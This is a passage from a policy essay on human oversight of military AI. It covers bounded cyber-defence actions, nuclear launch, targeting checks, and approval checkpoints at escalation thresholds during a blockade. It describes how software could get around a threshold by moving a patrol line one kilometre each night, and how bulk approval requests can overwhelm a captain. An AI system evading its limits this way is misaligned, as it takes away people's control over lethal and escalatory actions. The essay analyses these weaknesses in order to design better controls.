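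Cyber defence fits the argument best, provided the software takes only limited steps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes letting machines act within an approved range of reversible actions with limited consequences. A person can halt the machines in real time and check a sample of their actions afterwards. The paper calls this "on the loop", although a person who only sets the range and checks the sample is over it. Disconnecting an office laptop fits such a range, but shutting down a hospital network doesn't, because a patient may die before anyone restores it. Retaliating against a foreign server doesn't fit either, because the other government may respond.

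Missile defence and nuclear launch can both be urgent, so urgency alone doesn't determine the right position for the human. A ship that waits too long to shoot down a missile may sink, but a nuclear power with missiles hidden on submarines can usually wait and still retaliate. Launching on a false alarm could destroy both countries. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an expert commission formed for the international REAIM process on military AI recommended in 2025 that no AI program ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

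For target lists, software can search images and rank candidates under supervision over the loop, because a person will still consider each proposed strike. But that review won't reveal a launcher or a school that the software missed, so someone also has to test for omissions separately. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions one way to find such errors, by automatically comparing military records with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. This might have flagged the school in Minab, which had its own website. Such a check would be a good example of a limit designed around where errors are expected.

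A strike should normally need human approval, because nobody can undo it and investigators may take months to establish who died. An exception might be justified if a mobile launcher in an empty stretch of desert will drive away in four minutes. The commander would need good evidence that the area is empty, and the system's authority to strike should last hours instead of weeks.

### "Could we strike" and "should we"

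British targeting doctrine separates the legal adviser's question, "could we strike", from the policy adviser's, "should we". Limits on a system can help answer much of the legal question, for example by requiring confirmation of a target's identity, an up-to-date image and an estimate of civilian harm below a set level. Lawyers still have to judge difficult cases, but they apply the same rules each time.

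The policy question is harder to settle in advance. In an example from War on the Rocks, an enemy commander is in secret ceasefire talks. His compound is near a site of deep cultural importance, public support for the war is weakening, and he is preparing to leave for an unknown destination. The decision-maker has to weigh the lives the commander might take later against the probable end of the talks, with no agreed scale for comparing the two.

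A limit could cover this case. The few officials who know about the talks could put the commander on a list of people whom nobody may strike without a minister's approval, and they wouldn't need to give a reason. But they would have to know that he mattered before the software found him. If he then began planning an attack on a city, they would have to reconsider whether to keep him on the list.

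Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, asks which interests justify sacrificing soldiers' lives and when a state should seek peace instead of escalating. He argues that machine learning is poorly suited to these questions because strategic situations are new, data on events such as nuclear war is sparse, and opponents change the rules. He also doubts that governments can contain the effects of AI by limiting it to tactical decisions, since a small strike can have large political consequences.

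Johnson's claim that AI couldn't reliably even complement human judgment of the strategic environment predates today's language models, and it is hard to maintain now that the best systems forecast so well. His questions about values remain, because no forecast can answer them. War on the Rocks acknowledges that AI may one day surpass people at noticing nuance and anticipating strategic consequences. Even then, voters could hold a minister, but not a model, accountable for the choice.

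The premise that people can specify, monitor and enforce limits therefore holds only in part for strategic decisions. A cabinet can specify that its patrols must stay out of the rival's territorial waters and never fire first, and engineers can enforce those limits on drones. But ministers can't monitor how good decisions about blockades are, because they face almost no similar cases and disagree about what would count as success. If they could accept one bad decision in 100, the rule from *Counting the Bandages* would require about 300 blockades without a failure. The cabinet therefore still has to decide whether to impose a blockade, even if limits can govern the software that carries it out.

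### Mandatory approval at escalation thresholds

Several proposals put people over the loop for routine actions and require approval for dangerous ones. Annett and Giordano recommend mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds and logs that auditors can examine. Oktenli wants the required authority to depend on what an action might harm. A system could move a sensor on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. The system would also hand a case to a person if its data became less trustworthy or its proposed action conflicted with its own assessment. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for civilian decisions, with a person in the loop when a case exceeds a set value or involves vulnerable people.

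In the blockade, software could send up to six patrol drones to an area and have them follow ships without approval. A captain would have to approve a warning shot or the boarding of a merchant ship. Only the cabinet could allow forces to enter the rival's waters or fire on a warship. This would keep the cabinet out of thousands of routine decisions but in the loop for those most likely to start a war.

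A series of small moves can get around such thresholds. Suppose the software may move a patrol line up to two kilometres without approval. If it moves the line one kilometre closer to the rival's coast every night, the patrols will be 15 kilometres closer after 15 nights, although no single move crossed the threshold. The limit should therefore apply to the distance from the line ministers last approved.

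The rival may also see a threshold in a different place. A routine flight over a naval base might seem harmless to the cabinet's staff, but the rival may keep its nuclear submarines there and fear that an attack is coming. Officials who study the rival should help set the thresholds. If the rival reacts more strongly than expected, the next step should go to a person, even if the action that caused the reaction was routine.

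Requests for approval are also likely to arrive together, because a crisis makes many actions dangerous at once. If a captain receives 40 boarding requests in an hour, he may approve them as a group, as Hill and Gerras predict. Designers also have to specify what happens when nobody answers. An unanswered boarding request can lapse, since the merchant ship can wait or sail on, but a patrol ship needs separate authority to defend itself against missiles.

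AI could help people at these checkpoints. The War on the Rocks essay suggests an opposing AI system that tests each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It could remind the captain that a ship belongs to a neutral state or that an ally objected to the last boarding. But a lack of objections from this system shouldn't count as approval, because it may miss the same problems as the first.

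These designs are mostly proposals, and their supporters offer little evidence from realistic trials. A navy could begin by applying its planned thresholds to the records of past exercises and counting how many of the dangerous moves would have reached a person and how many requests that person would have received. If the thresholds caught nine out of ten dangerous moves with 12 requests a day, the navy could try them at sea, but if that took 400 requests a day, the captain would again be approving requests in a hurry.
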